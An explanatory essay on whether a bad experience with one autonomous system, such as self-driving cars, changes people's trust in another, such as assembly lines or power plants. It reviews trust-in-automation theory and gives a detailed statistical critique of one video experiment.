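# Trust Spillover Between Autonomous Systems, and Whether a Bad Experience with One Raises Trust in Another

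## What it means for trust to pass from one system to another

Trust spillover is a change in a person's trust in one automated system that comes from experience with a different one. Suppose someone watches half an hour of video in which self-driving cars change into the wrong lane and turn into oncoming traffic. A week later, a researcher asks the same person how reliable a robotic assembly line is. *Remotely seeing is believing* (Jin, Xiao and Hyde, 2026) put people in roughly this position. People may treat the video as evidence about the assembly line even though it seems irrelevant. The cars and the assembly line do different jobs, and nothing tells the viewer that they share a maker or any software.

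Trust in the assembly line could fall along with trust in the cars. This is carry-over, in which the second judgement moves in the same direction as the first experience, so good driving would raise trust in the assembly line. Trust in the assembly line could also stay the same, which would mean no spillover. Or it could rise, perhaps because a machine that works looks better after one that didn't. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. Contrast can also lower trust, when an excellent first system makes an ordinary second one look worse.

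All of these outcomes are comparisons, so their meaning depends on the baseline. Suppose an experiment compares people who first saw a bad system with people who first saw a good one. If those who saw the bad system trust the second system more, the bad system may have raised their trust, or the good system may have lowered the other group's. Distinguishing these explanations requires a third group that saw no first system.

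Jin and colleagues describe the bad video as a form of priming. Here, "negative priming" means showing people a badly performing system before they judge another one. "Negative" describes the first system's performance and doesn't specify whether trust in the second rises or falls. *The Impact of Categorical Proximity on Positive and Negative Priming* (2026) explains that cognitive psychologists use the same phrase for the slower recognition of something a person has previously ignored. That effect concerns attention and reaction times, and is unrelated to whether a bad experience with a car raises trust in a robot.

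### What trust in a machine is

A cyber-physical system is a machine or installation in which software monitors and controls a physical process. Examples include self-driving cars, power plants, assembly lines and smart homes. Most research on trust in these systems uses the older and broader term "automation". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, applies the term to any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This includes programs that only give advice.

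Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Because trust is an attitude, it is separate from reliance, which is behaviour and also depends on workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill. Lee and See hold that trust is not really in play when a person doesn't depend on the machine for anything. What someone reports after watching a video of an assembly line may therefore be closer to a judgement that the machine is trustworthy than to trust in the full sense.

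Lee and See divide the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliably it has worked so far. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. People also draw inferences from one kind to another, so a bad experience with one machine can affect trust in others. A car's turn into traffic is information about that car's performance. A viewer who concludes that software can't make sense of a busy scene is drawing an inference about process, and that conclusion could apply to any machine with cameras and a computer. A viewer who concludes that companies release these machines before they are ready is drawing an inference about purpose, and that suspicion could apply to even more machines.

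### Why the layers of trust should spill over by different amounts

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a later review also called *Trust in automation*, examined 101 papers containing 127 experiments and sorted the variation in people's trust into dispositional, situational and learned layers. Their model describes where trust comes from and was not built to predict spillover, but each layer suggests a different amount of it.

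Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust technology before meeting a particular system. Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, trace it to personality, culture, demographics and the person's whole history with technology. Because it applies to every machine, any change in it should affect trust in an assembly line as much as trust in the next car. But it builds up over years, so thirty minutes of bad driving should barely change it. Any spillover through dispositional trust would probably affect many systems, but only slightly.

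Situational trust is a person's trust in a system at a given moment, which depends on the task, the risk and what the system is doing. Most of it should end with the situation. Mood is the part most likely to carry over. Miller and colleagues had a humanoid household robot approach people twice, on the theory that people who meet an unfamiliar robot treat their own feelings as information about it. They found that people's general disposition affected their initial trust in the robot through how anxious they felt at the time. Someone still shaken by the car video might therefore trust the next system less, though this seems much less likely a week later.

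Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of a particular system. Read strictly, this definition rules out spillover, because what a person has learned about a car is not about an assembly line. Miller and colleagues allow for spillover by dividing learned trust into two kinds. Initial learned trust rests on whatever information a person has before dealing with the system, while dynamic learned trust changes as the person deals with it. Someone who has never seen a machine has little information about it, so their initial trust must also draw on other sources. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* (2023), a paper on fully automated driving, names two such sources: general disposition and indirect experience, such as what other people have said. Lee and See likewise hold that past experience in similar situations sets the starting level of trust. If that is right, spillover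 through learned trust should be strongest before the second machine has done anything, and it should depend on how similar the two machines seem.

### How far apart the two systems are

Similarity comes in degrees, and a rough scale helps to keep the research in order.

| Distance | Example | What the pair has in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two functions of one device | Cruise control and lane keeping in the same car | Maker, hardware, often software |
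| Two devices on one panel | Two gauges, each with its own automatic aid | Operator, workplace, usually the task |
| Two products of one kind | Self-driving cars from rival companies | Purpose and much of the technology |
| Two kinds of machine | A self-driving car and a robotic assembly line | Little beyond software being in control |

The order isn't strict, because two driverless taxis from rival firms may well seem more alike than a fuel gauge and a radar screen side by side.

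*Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) gives the example of a failure in a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead. A driver who then loses trust only in the cruise control has component-specific trust. A driver who also loses trust in the car's other automatic functions has system-wide trust. Lee and See describe this difference in terms of "functional specificity", which is high when a person's trust in each function depends on that function's record and low when it depends on the system as a whole.

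Experiments with two or more devices on one panel have had conflicting results on whether trust in one device affects trust in another. In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), 36 people monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one impression of how reliable the whole system was, rather than judge each aid separately. Yet Lee and See, reviewing earlier experiments with simulated industrial plants, report that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. They add that how much operators separate their trust in different controllers depends on what information they get and what they are trying to do. So even among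 devices on the same panel, the details of the set-up can determine whether trust in one affects trust in another.

Applying a result about similar systems to dissimilar ones, or the reverse, is even riskier. An operator may combine trust in two systems because they serve the same job and one running score is less work than two. That reason doesn't apply to a car used one week and a power plant the next. Likewise, finding no spillover between a car and a power plant wouldn't show that drivers still trust the lane keeping after the cruise control fails. Theory doesn't settle the untested cases either. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, points out that models of trust include "context" but seem to mean variation within one domain, such as transport. Pak treats the effect of changing the domain itself as an open empirical question.

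### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort measures of trust into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. Most studies use self-reports, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026).

A self-report is usually a questionnaire on which people rate how much they agree with a list of statements. The preprint of the car-video experiment, Jin, Xiao and Hyde's *Remotely Seeing Is Believing* (2025), lists all 18 of its statements. For example, "The system performs reliably" is about performance, "I understand how the system operates" is about process, and "The system is designed to act in the best interest of people" is about purpose. The researchers replaced "the system" with the machine's name. They left the word "trust" out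 of the statements so that people would judge the machine's behaviour without first thinking about what trust means.

Reliance is what people do with the machine. A researcher can record whether they choose manual or automatic control, or how often they change their own answer when an aid disagrees with it. These records don't always measure the same thing as a questionnaire. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) collects cases in which the two differed. In one, people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match how they used it. In another, people answered comprehension questions with the help of a chatbot, and the trust they reported differed so much from the trust they showed that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

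An operator who is managing a faulty device has less attention for the sound one beside it, and may stop using the sound one properly for that reason alone. In a log of behaviour, this would look like trust spillover even if the operator's opinion of the second device hadn't changed. When the two machines are of different kinds, there is often no behaviour to log, since someone watching a video of a power plant has no controls to hand over. Results for similar machines and for different kinds are therefore likely to rest on different measures, which makes them harder to compare.

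### Before or after the second system has worked

When trust is measured probably matters as much as how it is measured. Before people see the second system work, their ratings rest on expectation, so these ratings are the clearest measure of what they brought from the first. Later ratings mix that expectation with what people have just seen, and can give a different result. In the video experiment, the groups had similar trust ratings at the start of the second session, but some groups differed by the end.

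Carry-over can appear as soon as a researcher names the second machine. A contrast effect is easier to imagine after people have watched that machine work, when they can compare its performance with the earlier failure. If a study reports only how much trust changed, readers can easily mistake one for the other. In an invented example, people rate their trust in an assembly line from 0 to 100. Those who saw bad cars rate it at 50 beforehand and 70 after watching it work well, while those who saw good cars go from 60 to 70. Both groups finish at 70, so the bad start did not leave anyone trusting the assembly line more. Trust rose by 20 points after the bad start and by 10 after the good one because the first group began 10 points lower and the assembly line's good work closed the gap. If the first group had finished at 80 and the second at 70, that would be a contrast effect.

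### Why misplaced trust is costly

Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their examples of overtrust include pilots who left an autopilot in charge as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust led operators in some paper mills to reject automatic controllers, so the mills lost part of the benefit. Both errors also occur with newer systems. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) notes that people who overestimate a system may watch it less carefully, and people who underestimate it may ignore correct output.

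After a car fails, people could trust a robotic assembly line too little or too much. Carry-over might lead them to refuse a sound one, and a contrast effect might lead them to supervise a mediocre one too loosely. But spillover can also be justified. If the car and the assembly line run the same faulty software, a crash is a good reason to worry about the robots, and someone who treats the two as unrelated has misjudged them.

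## The experiment with cars, power plants and assembly lines

The car-video experiment mainly tested whether people's trust in a machine changes when they only watch it on a screen. Spillover was a secondary question, and Jin and colleagues leave it out of their abstract. They predicted that people who had watched self-driving cars fail would, a week later, trust a power plant or an assembly line less than people who had watched the cars drive well.

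The results didn't support this. Before the second video, the groups gave similar ratings to the plants and assembly lines. After it, the people who had started with the bad cars gave higher ratings on average. Jin and colleagues take the similar ratings before the video as a sign that trust does not transfer between distinct systems, and the higher ratings afterward as a sign that a bad first system raises trust in a good one.

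Both readings are less certain than they appear. The groups were so small that the experiment could detect only a large difference at the start of the second session, and the statistical evidence for the contrast effect comes only from 17 people who watched the videos together.

### What the participants did

Jin and colleagues recruited 83 adults from Vanderbilt University in Nashville, from nearby colleges, and through flyers and social media. About 70% were students, and about half were between 18 and 26. Each could earn a $30 gift card by attending two sessions a week apart, and 75 attended both. The researchers note that older adults tend to report more distrust of technology, so the participants' trust scores may be higher than the general public's would be.

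The experiment had four groups, with participants assigned at random. Two groups first watched cars driving badly and two watched cars driving well. A week later, one group from each pair watched a power plant and the other watched a robotic assembly line.

| Group | First video | Second video | Finishers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cars driving badly | Power plant working well | 20 |
| 2 | Cars driving badly | Assembly line working well | 17 |
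| 3 | Cars driving well | Power plant working well | 17 |
| 4 | Cars driving well | Assembly line working well | 21 |

Each video ran for 30 minutes and used real footage. The researchers removed most of the original sound and added the same neutral instrumental music to all of them. Every participant watched the car video first, and no video showed a power plant or assembly line failing, so the experiment only tests spillover from cars to industrial systems that work well.

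The week-long gap was meant to make people less likely to remember their earlier answers and to give them time to absorb whatever they had learned about the cars. It also gave any passing mood time to fade, so an effect still present after a week would be more interesting than one measured five minutes later, though probably smaller.

Before and after each video, participants rated 18 statements from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed the scores of negative statements, such as "A malfunction of the system is likely during normal use", and added up the scores for a total between 18 and 90. They call this total "learned trust", though at the start of the second session it could only reflect expectations.

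Before the first video, participants also answered six questions about cyber-physical systems in general, which measured their dispositional trust. Jin and colleagues report an average total of 21.5 out of 30, where 18 would mean a neutral answer to every question. The four groups did not differ significantly. They may still have differed somewhat in trust, but participants were assigned at random, so there is no reason to expect a large imbalance.

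The researchers misread a Shapiro-Wilk test of these scores, which checks whether data depart from a normal distribution (a bell curve). They took the result, p = 0.04, as confirmation that the scores were normal, but a low p-value on this test is evidence that they were not. The error has little effect on the spillover results, because the tests behind those results don't assume a normal distribution.

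A more important gap is that participants answered the six general questions only in the first session. If they had answered them again a week later, the researchers could have checked whether bad driving had lowered participants' trust in technology generally, which is one way carry-over might work.

### Trust in the cars

The first session worked more or less as planned. Trust in self-driving cars fell in both groups that watched bad driving (p < 0.001 in each). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the video made no difference, and researchers usually call a value below 0.05 statistically significant.

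Trust rose clearly in one of the two good-car groups, the one that later watched the assembly line (p < 0.001). The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks people's changes by size and adds up the ranks of the rises and of the falls separately. The smaller sum in this group was 1.5, so only one person's trust fell, and by about the smallest amount that anyone's trust changed.

Trust rose less in the good-car group that later watched the power plant, and the rise was not significant (p = 0.131). One participant in this group gave the cars the lowest possible rating on almost every statement after watching them drive well. Without that person, the p-value drops to 0.074, still above the usual threshold for significance. When the researchers combined the two good-car groups, with this participant included, the rise was significant at p < 0.001, as was the fall in the combined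 bad-car groups. Dividing each person's score by their dispositional trust did not change either conclusion.

So people change their minds about a machine even when they have only watched it. Answering the questions twice can't by itself explain both changes, because trust fell after one video and rose after the other, with the same survey and procedure.

### Before the second video

When participants came back a week later, they rated power plants or assembly lines before seeing either. Jin and colleagues found no significant differences among the four groups, which they describe as slightly surprising given how differently the groups had rated cars. They conjecture that participants did not transfer their trust from one system to another. They chart the scores but report no averages or test results for the comparison.

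The problem with this reading is that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the idea that two groups are the same, but never evidence for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a guide for biologists. A non-significant result may mean that there was no difference or that the study was too small to find one. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) add, in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, that a small sample can only detect large effects.

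How large an effect did this experiment need? For a comparison of two averages, a standard approximation is:

smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The answer is in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around their average. The group sizes are n₁ and n₂. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

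The formula gives 0.92 standard deviations for the two power-plant groups (20 and 17 people) and 0.91 for the two assembly-line groups (17 and 21). Combining both bad-car groups (37 people) and comparing them with both good-car groups (38 people) lowers the figure to 0.65, provided the analysis accounts for half of each side having rated a different machine.

A difference of 0.9 standard deviations is large enough to put about 82% of one group above the other group's average. If individual scores had a standard deviation of, say, 10 points, the difference would be equivalent to everyone in one group answering half of the 18 statements a full step lower. Many psychologists would consider half a standard deviation a respectable difference, but a comparison of a single pair of groups would fail to detect it about two times in three, and the combined comparison would fail more than four times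 in ten.

There is also little reason to expect a large carry-over here. The two machines share almost nothing except software, a week has passed, and any change in people's general trust in technology should be slight. Suppose the videos left the bad-car and good-car groups two standard deviations apart in their trust in cars, and a quarter of that gap carried over to assembly lines. That would be substantial spillover between such different machines, but the experiment would probably have missed it.

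Halsey recommends equivalence tests for situations like this one. The researcher decides what size of difference would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Jin and colleagues didn't run one, and it wouldn't have helped them much. Even if the two assembly-line groups had started with the same average, samples of 17 and 21 could have ruled out only differences of more than about 0.55 standard deviations.

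The starting scores are evidence against massive carry-over, in which people who watch a car turn into traffic come to distrust automated machinery in general. Moderate carry-over or a small contrast effect remains possible.

The researchers also didn't ask participants about power plants or assembly lines before showing them the cars, which limits the findings. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between people who saw bad driving and people who saw good driving, but that comparison can't detect a change that both videos caused. If half an hour of any self-driving car made people warier of automated machines, or more comfortable with them, all four groups would have shifted together. Earlier ratings would also have let the researchers measure how each person changed, which usually gives more precise estimates from a small sample.

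### After the second video

Trust rose in all four groups after they watched the power plant or assembly line work well (p < 0.001 in each). This time there was no badly performing system for comparison, so some of the rise could come from answering the same survey again. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn about this problem in any before-and-after measurement without a suitable control.

The final scores are the more important result for spillover. Both bad-car groups finished with higher average scores than both good-car groups, so they did more than catch up from a low start.

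Jin and colleagues compared the final scores of each bad-car group with those of each good-car group, using four Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. Each test calculates the share of each group that scored at or below every possible score, and the result is the largest gap between the two shares. A gap of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

| Comparison | Same second video? | Largest gap | p |
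| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad cars then plant, against good cars then plant | Yes | 0.203 | 0.745 |
| Bad cars then assembly line, against good cars then assembly line | Yes | 0.556 | 0.004 |
| Bad cars then plant, against good cars then assembly line | No | 0.200 | 0.832 |
| Bad cars then assembly line, against good cars then plant | No | 0.529 | 0.016 |

The researchers correctly describe half of these comparisons as significant, but this is misleading because two of the four compare people who rated different machines. Those two can't isolate spillover. When one group has just watched an assembly line and the other a power plant, a difference in ratings could come from the cars, the machines themselves, or how appealing the second video was.

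That leaves one test for each machine. The power plant test shows no sign of a difference, because two groups of this size drawn from the same population would show a gap of 0.203 or more about three times in four. The assembly line test shows a clear difference.

Given the group sizes and the bad-car group's higher average, the assembly-line gap of 0.556 almost certainly means that 12 of the 17 people in the bad-car group scored above some level that only 3 of the 20 in the good-car group exceeded. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would be roughly one and a half standard deviations apart. That is probably an overestimate, because the test measures the gap at the point where the groups differ most, and because small samples tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect, as Makin and Orban de Xivry note.

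The good-car group in that comparison should have 21 people, but the reported results fit a group of 20. With groups of 17 and 21, the gap can only be a multiple of 1/357, and no such multiple rounds to the reported 0.556. With 17 and 20, both the gap and the p-value fit. So one person's final score seems to be missing from the analysis, even though Jin and colleagues say that all 75 finishers completed every survey. This matters little, because the p-value would still be about 0.01 even if the missing score were high, which would narrow the gap most.

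The tests also don't establish that bad cars raise trust in assembly lines but not in power plants. A significant result in one pair of groups and a non-significant result in another doesn't show that the effects differ, and Makin and Orban de Xivry list this inference as a common mistake. The two effects should be compared in a single test. An analysis of all four groups, with the car video and the second machine as separate factors, could have estimated the video's overall effect and tested whether it depended on the machine. Jin and colleagues combined pairs of groups for the first session but report no combined analysis for the second.

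The plants might also have shown less contrast because the good-car group that went on to the power plant was the one whose trust in cars had not clearly risen. If a contrast effect depends on how differently people felt about the first machine, the smaller difference between that group and its bad-car counterpart would produce less contrast.

Another weakness is that the researchers compared final scores without adjusting for each person's starting score. If the bad-car group happened to start with trust in assembly lines half a standard deviation higher, the test at the start of the session would probably have missed it, and the difference could have carried over into the final scores and looked like a contrast effect. Comparing people with similar starting scores, or at least comparing how much each person's score rose, would have dealt with this. A starting difference of that size is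 unlikely to explain the whole assembly-line result, but it could explain a good part of it.

### Seventeen people in one meeting

Running four tests raises the probability that at least one result will be significant by chance. Jin and colleagues mention a Holm-Bonferroni correction for their tests of dispositional trust but not for the final scores. For four tests, the correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 4, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by 3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

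The smallest p-value, 0.004, is well below its limit of 0.0125, and the next, 0.016, is just below its limit of 0.0167. Both results therefore remain significant, while the third, at 0.745, is not. If we count only the two comparisons with the same second video, the limit for the smallest p-value rises to 0.025, which 0.004 is still well below. Multiple testing is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the finding.

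Both significant results involve the same group, the 17 people who watched bad cars and then an assembly line. They ended with higher trust than the people who watched good cars and then an assembly line, and higher trust than those who watched good cars and then a power plant. The group that watched bad cars and then a power plant did not differ detectably from either good-car group. The second significant result therefore adds less evidence than it seems to, because anything unusual about those 17 people would affect both tests.

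A group's ratings could easily have been unusual, because its members did not form their opinions separately. Jin and colleagues write that the users in a group all joined "a single Zoom meeting". The video began once everyone had arrived, and they could read one another's comments as it played. This strongly suggests that each group met just once per session. If a few people in the assembly-line meeting typed early on that the robots were amazing, those comments may have raised the other members' ratings, but the statistical tests treat the group's ratings as 17 independent opinions.

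Random assignment doesn't remove this problem. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, expects some correlation to develop among people who take part in a study together, including in virtual groups with randomly assigned members. The correlation may be negligible at the start and grow as people interact.

The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in scores that lies between groups rather than within them. In a group of m people with intraclass correlation ρ, the variance of the group average is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if their scores were independent. With 18 people and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.85, so the 18 provide about as much information as 10 people who watched alone.

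By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.07 would be enough to raise the assembly-line result from p = 0.004 to above 0.05, and about 0.03 would be enough for the result at p = 0.016. A correlation of 0.07 means that 7% of the variation in final scores came from which meeting people attended. At that level, the main evidence for a contrast effect would no longer be significant. The true figure is unknown, but 7% is not a lot for people who had spent half an hour reading each other's verdicts.

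The design also makes it impossible to estimate the figure from the assembly-line comparison. There was only one meeting on each side, so the effect of the videos can't be separated from the effect of the meetings. Keller, Deemer and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, criticise an exercise trial with the same flaw. Its organisers gave three college campuses a different training programme each and used a fourth as the control. Keller and colleagues argue that no statistical method could then separate the effect of a programme from the effect of a campus. The car-video experiment is better designed, since the researchers assigned individuals at random and the groups should have started out much alike. But it still can't separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of whatever happened within the group afterwards.

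The first session allows a partial check for group influence, which Jin and colleagues do not report. The two good-car groups watched the same video, so any difference between them would have to come from chance or from the groups themselves. In one group, all but one of the people whose scores changed moved upwards, while the other group's change was not significant. This contrast between a significant and a non-significant result doesn't show that the groups truly differed, and one extremely negative participant accounts for some of it. Still, group influence might produce such a contrast, and a direct comparison of the two groups would have been informative.

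Jin and colleagues recognise the issue in general terms. They cite research on how people adjust their trust to others' reactions, and they suggest comparing viewers in groups with viewers who watch alone. They don't discuss what it means for the reliability of their own p-values.

### What the good cars may have done

Even if the assembly-line difference is real, and not a product of one lively meeting, it is unclear which video caused it. Every participant saw either bad cars or good ones first, and none saw a neutral video or went straight to the assembly line. Jin and colleagues nevertheless write that the bad cars led participants "to place even greater trust in other CPS [cyber-physical systems] that behaved positively".

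So the good cars may have made the assembly line look worse. A car driving itself through live traffic is arguably more impressive than a robot arm repeating one movement, and someone who had watched half an hour of such driving might find the assembly line ordinary by comparison. That would still be a contrast effect, but not one in which a bad experience raised trust.

A third group that watched something unrelated in the first session could have settled this. Makin and Orban de Xivry advise researchers who lack an adequate control to present their conclusions as tentative. Jin and colleagues say that a larger study should test the idea, but they write about the bad cars in causal terms. Adding more participants to the same four groups would also not answer this question.

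The researchers expected the bad-car groups to finish lower. They noticed the contrast effect only in the results, and the explanation for it came after the data. This doesn't make the p-values wrong, because they used two-sided tests, which allow for a difference in either direction.

### Reactions during the videos

Jin and colleagues also measured situational trust by recording what people felt while they watched. Every five minutes, participants had 30 seconds to click a button for the emotion closest to their reaction. The researchers took most of the emotions from an existing list, leaving out ones participants were unlikely to feel, such as longing and lust. They arranged the emotions in opposite pairs and added "safe" and "unsafe". A positive emotion counted as +1 and a negative one as −1.

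People watching the bad cars quickly settled near −1, and people watching the good cars drifted up towards +1. In the second session, the group that had seen the bad cars and now watched the assembly line was again strongly positive. But the scores of all four groups overlapped, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from the differences. The measure is crude, since mild approval and delight both count as +1.

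The written comments allowed finer distinctions. After 7, 17 and 27 minutes, participants typed answers to questions about how well the system did its job, how easy it was to understand, and whether its design took people's safety and interests into account. The researchers ran the answers through DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify text as positive or negative. They subtracted the probability of "negative" from the probability of "positive" to get a score between −1 and +1.

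Comments on the bad cars were significantly more negative than those in every other condition (p < 0.001). The researchers found one other significant difference (p < 0.001), between the bad-car group's comments on the assembly line and the good-car group's comments in the first session. Jin and colleagues present this as further evidence that a bad first system raises trust in a later one.

This result is weak evidence that a bad experience with one autonomous system raises trust in another, because it compares comments about an assembly line with comments about cars. People may find more to praise in an assembly line. The relevant comparison is between the two groups that watched the assembly line, one after bad cars and one after good cars, and the researchers report no significant difference between them.

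It's also unclear how the analysis accounted for each person answering three times. If the tests treated every answer as coming from a separate participant, the p-values are too small. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this mistake inflating the units of analysis.

The researchers conclude, more cautiously, that what people saw in the first session generally did not affect their situational trust in the second. They suggest that a week may have been long enough for people to reset, or that people thought of the two kinds of system separately. This is hard to reconcile with their claim of a contrast effect in the survey. If the assembly line looked better to people who remembered the bad cars, some of that should probably have appeared in their reactions as they watched. The data from the buttons and comments are noisy enough that the effect could have been there without showing up, so they neither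 refute nor support the survey result.

### What a repeat would need

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since Jin and colleagues posted their results on 12 September 2025. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, a repeat would need about 64 people in each group, more than three times as many as here, and adding a neutral first video would require at least one more group. Participants would have to watch alone, or in many separate meetings for each video. The researchers' web application already gives every participant their own screen, so watching alone should not be hard to arrange.

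Looking at individuals as well as averages would also help. According to Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026), Chung and Yang studied how people working in a team with more than one automated agent judged one agent in the presence of another. Some people's judgements of the two agents moved together, a smaller number moved apart, and some showed no influence. These proportions may not apply to watching a car one week and a power plant the next, which is a very different setting. But if viewers of the car videos varied in the same way, some could have come back trusting assembly lines less and others more, with little effect on the group averages at the start of the second session.

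## Why trust might spread, stay put or move the opposite way

Several theories could explain why a bad experience with a self-driving car changes someone's trust in an automated assembly line, or has no effect on it. Their predictions differ about trust before the assembly line has done anything, trust after it has worked well, and whether people would act differently or only report a different level of trust. Most of the theories come from research on how people judge other people, products and websites, so applying them to machines involves some guesswork.

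### Learning about a category

The simplest account treats the first machine as evidence about the second. Someone who sees a self-driving car fail learns about that car, and perhaps also about software-controlled machines in general. How far their trust in another machine should move depends on how much they believe the two have in common:

expected change in B = change in A × share of quality in common

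Suppose someone expects both a car (A) and an assembly line (B) to perform well 80% of the time. After the video, they lower their estimate for the car by 30 points, to 50%. If they think the share is 0.5, they should now expect the assembly line to perform well 65% of the time. If they think it is 0.1, their estimate for the assembly line should fall by only 3 points, to 77%, and a change that small would be very hard to detect in groups of about 20 people.

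To define the share more exactly, suppose each machine's quality is the sum of a common part, such as the general state of control software, and its own part, such as the car's cameras. If the parts are independent and the person's uncertainty about each follows a bell curve, the share is the variance of the common part divided by the variance of A's total quality, where variance measures how unsure the person is. So someone who was already certain that all software is full of bugs learns little about assembly lines from one more buggy car. Someone who thinks all algorithms are much alike will use a share close to 1.

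Watching the assembly line work gives people direct evidence about it. Suppose it performs well 90% of the time, and people give this three-quarters of the weight and their earlier expectation one quarter. Someone who expected 65% after seeing the bad car ends at about 84%, and someone who still expected 80% ends at about 88%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to just under 4, but the person who saw the bad car still expects less of the assembly line.

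As long as the share is between 0 and 1, and both people weigh the new evidence alike, this account predicts either carry-over or no effect. It predicts contrast only if the share is negative, meaning the person takes one machine's weakness as a sign of the other's strength. This might happen with rivals. If two companies have chosen opposite designs for a self-driving car and only one design can be right, a crash by one company's car is evidence for the other's design. With a share of −0.2, the 30-point fall in A would raise B from 80% to 86%. People have no obvious reason to think this way about a car and an assembly line.

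In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) develop much fuller models of how trust moves between tasks. One model uses the words that describe each task to place it on a kind of map, then updates trust with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Their experiment with 32 people supports the general idea. After people saw a household robot or a simulated car attempt two tasks, their trust changed more for other tasks of the same type than for tasks of a different type.

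Soh and colleagues also report that trust changed for tasks of a different type, though by less. They recorded the size of each change and ignored its direction, so this doesn't prove that trust carries over between unlike tasks. Random variation in people's answers would raise the average change above zero, and a contrast effect would count the same as carry-over.

Difficulty may matter as well as similarity. Soh and colleagues expected distrust to spread more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones. A robot that can't pick up a plastic cup probably can't be trusted with a glass one, but a robot that drops the glass might still manage the plastic. Most people probably consider driving through traffic harder than repeating one movement in a factory, so a car's failure is weak evidence about an assembly line. Distrust might spread more if people saw a failing assembly line first and a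 car second than it did in the order Jin and colleagues used.

### Ties between the two systems

People may also connect two things that aren't alike because they believe the two have dealings with each other. Trust transfer theory, which comes from research on online shopping, describes how a person's initial trust in something unfamiliar can rest on its relationship with something they already know. Stewart (1999), in *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites*, derived the idea from the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, which holds that people are uncomfortable liking one of two linked things and disliking the other. Someone who trusts a magazine and learns that it works with an unknown shop can avoid this discomfort by trusting the shop too.

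Stewart later tested this in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*. A link from one website to another made people more likely to think the two organisations were similar and did business together, and these beliefs raised their trust in the linked site.

Trust may spread more through a business relationship than through similarity. *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction of Hypertext Links* (Stewart and Zhang, 2002) reports a pretest in which 114 people shopped for a laptop using a computing magazine's website and the site of an unknown vendor. The more people thought the two organisations interacted, the more they trusted the vendor. Perceived similarity had no detectable effect, though the pretest was too small to rule out a modest one. The result suggests that viewers who hear that one company programmed both the car and the assembly line would lose more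 trust in the assembly line than viewers who only notice that both run on software. Nothing in the car videos suggested such a tie, so this theory gives little reason to expect carry-over.

Most of this research is about gaining trust, and it's less clear whether distrust spreads the same way. Stewart and Zhang set out two hypotheses. People may form an impression of a linked pair from whichever member they meet first and fit later information to it. Meeting an unknown vendor first could then lower their trust in a magazine they would otherwise have trusted. Or trust may always pass from the better-known party to the lesser-known one, in which case the vendor gains trust whichever site people visit first. The pretest results didn't show which hypothesis was right. If the first one is, a bad first experience with a car could also affect how people interpret what a linked assembly line does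 once it is running.

### When the bad example becomes the standard

*Constructing reality and its alternatives* (Schwarz and Bless, 1991) sets out the inclusion/exclusion model, in which the same bad example can produce either carry-over or contrast. *Mental Construal Processes* (Schwarz and Bless, 2007) explains that a judgement based on something's features requires a mental picture of the thing and a standard to compare it with. People form both on the spot from whatever comes to mind most easily. A bad example lowers the rating if it becomes part of the picture (carry-over), but raises it if it becomes part of the standard (contrast), because the thing being judged then looks better by comparison.

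A bad member lowers people's rating of a category because it is part of what they are rating. When they rate another member, the bad one can serve only as a standard of comparison, which makes the other look better. This is why thinking about a scandal-ridden politician can lower trust in politicians generally and raise trust in other individual politicians. By the same logic, a self-driving car that fails should lower people's trust in autonomous systems as a whole but make a particular autonomous assembly line look better. A researcher could test this by asking about both in the same session.

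Category boundaries are flexible. *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects* (Bless and Schwarz, 2010) describes an experiment in which people learned about an Italian carmaker's existing models and then judged a new one called the Milano. When the older models were also named after Italian cities, people judged the Milano in line with the brand's image. When the older models had names such as Circle and Triangle, people contrasted the Milano with the brand. If names can change how people group products, it is hard to predict whether people will group a car with an assembly line.

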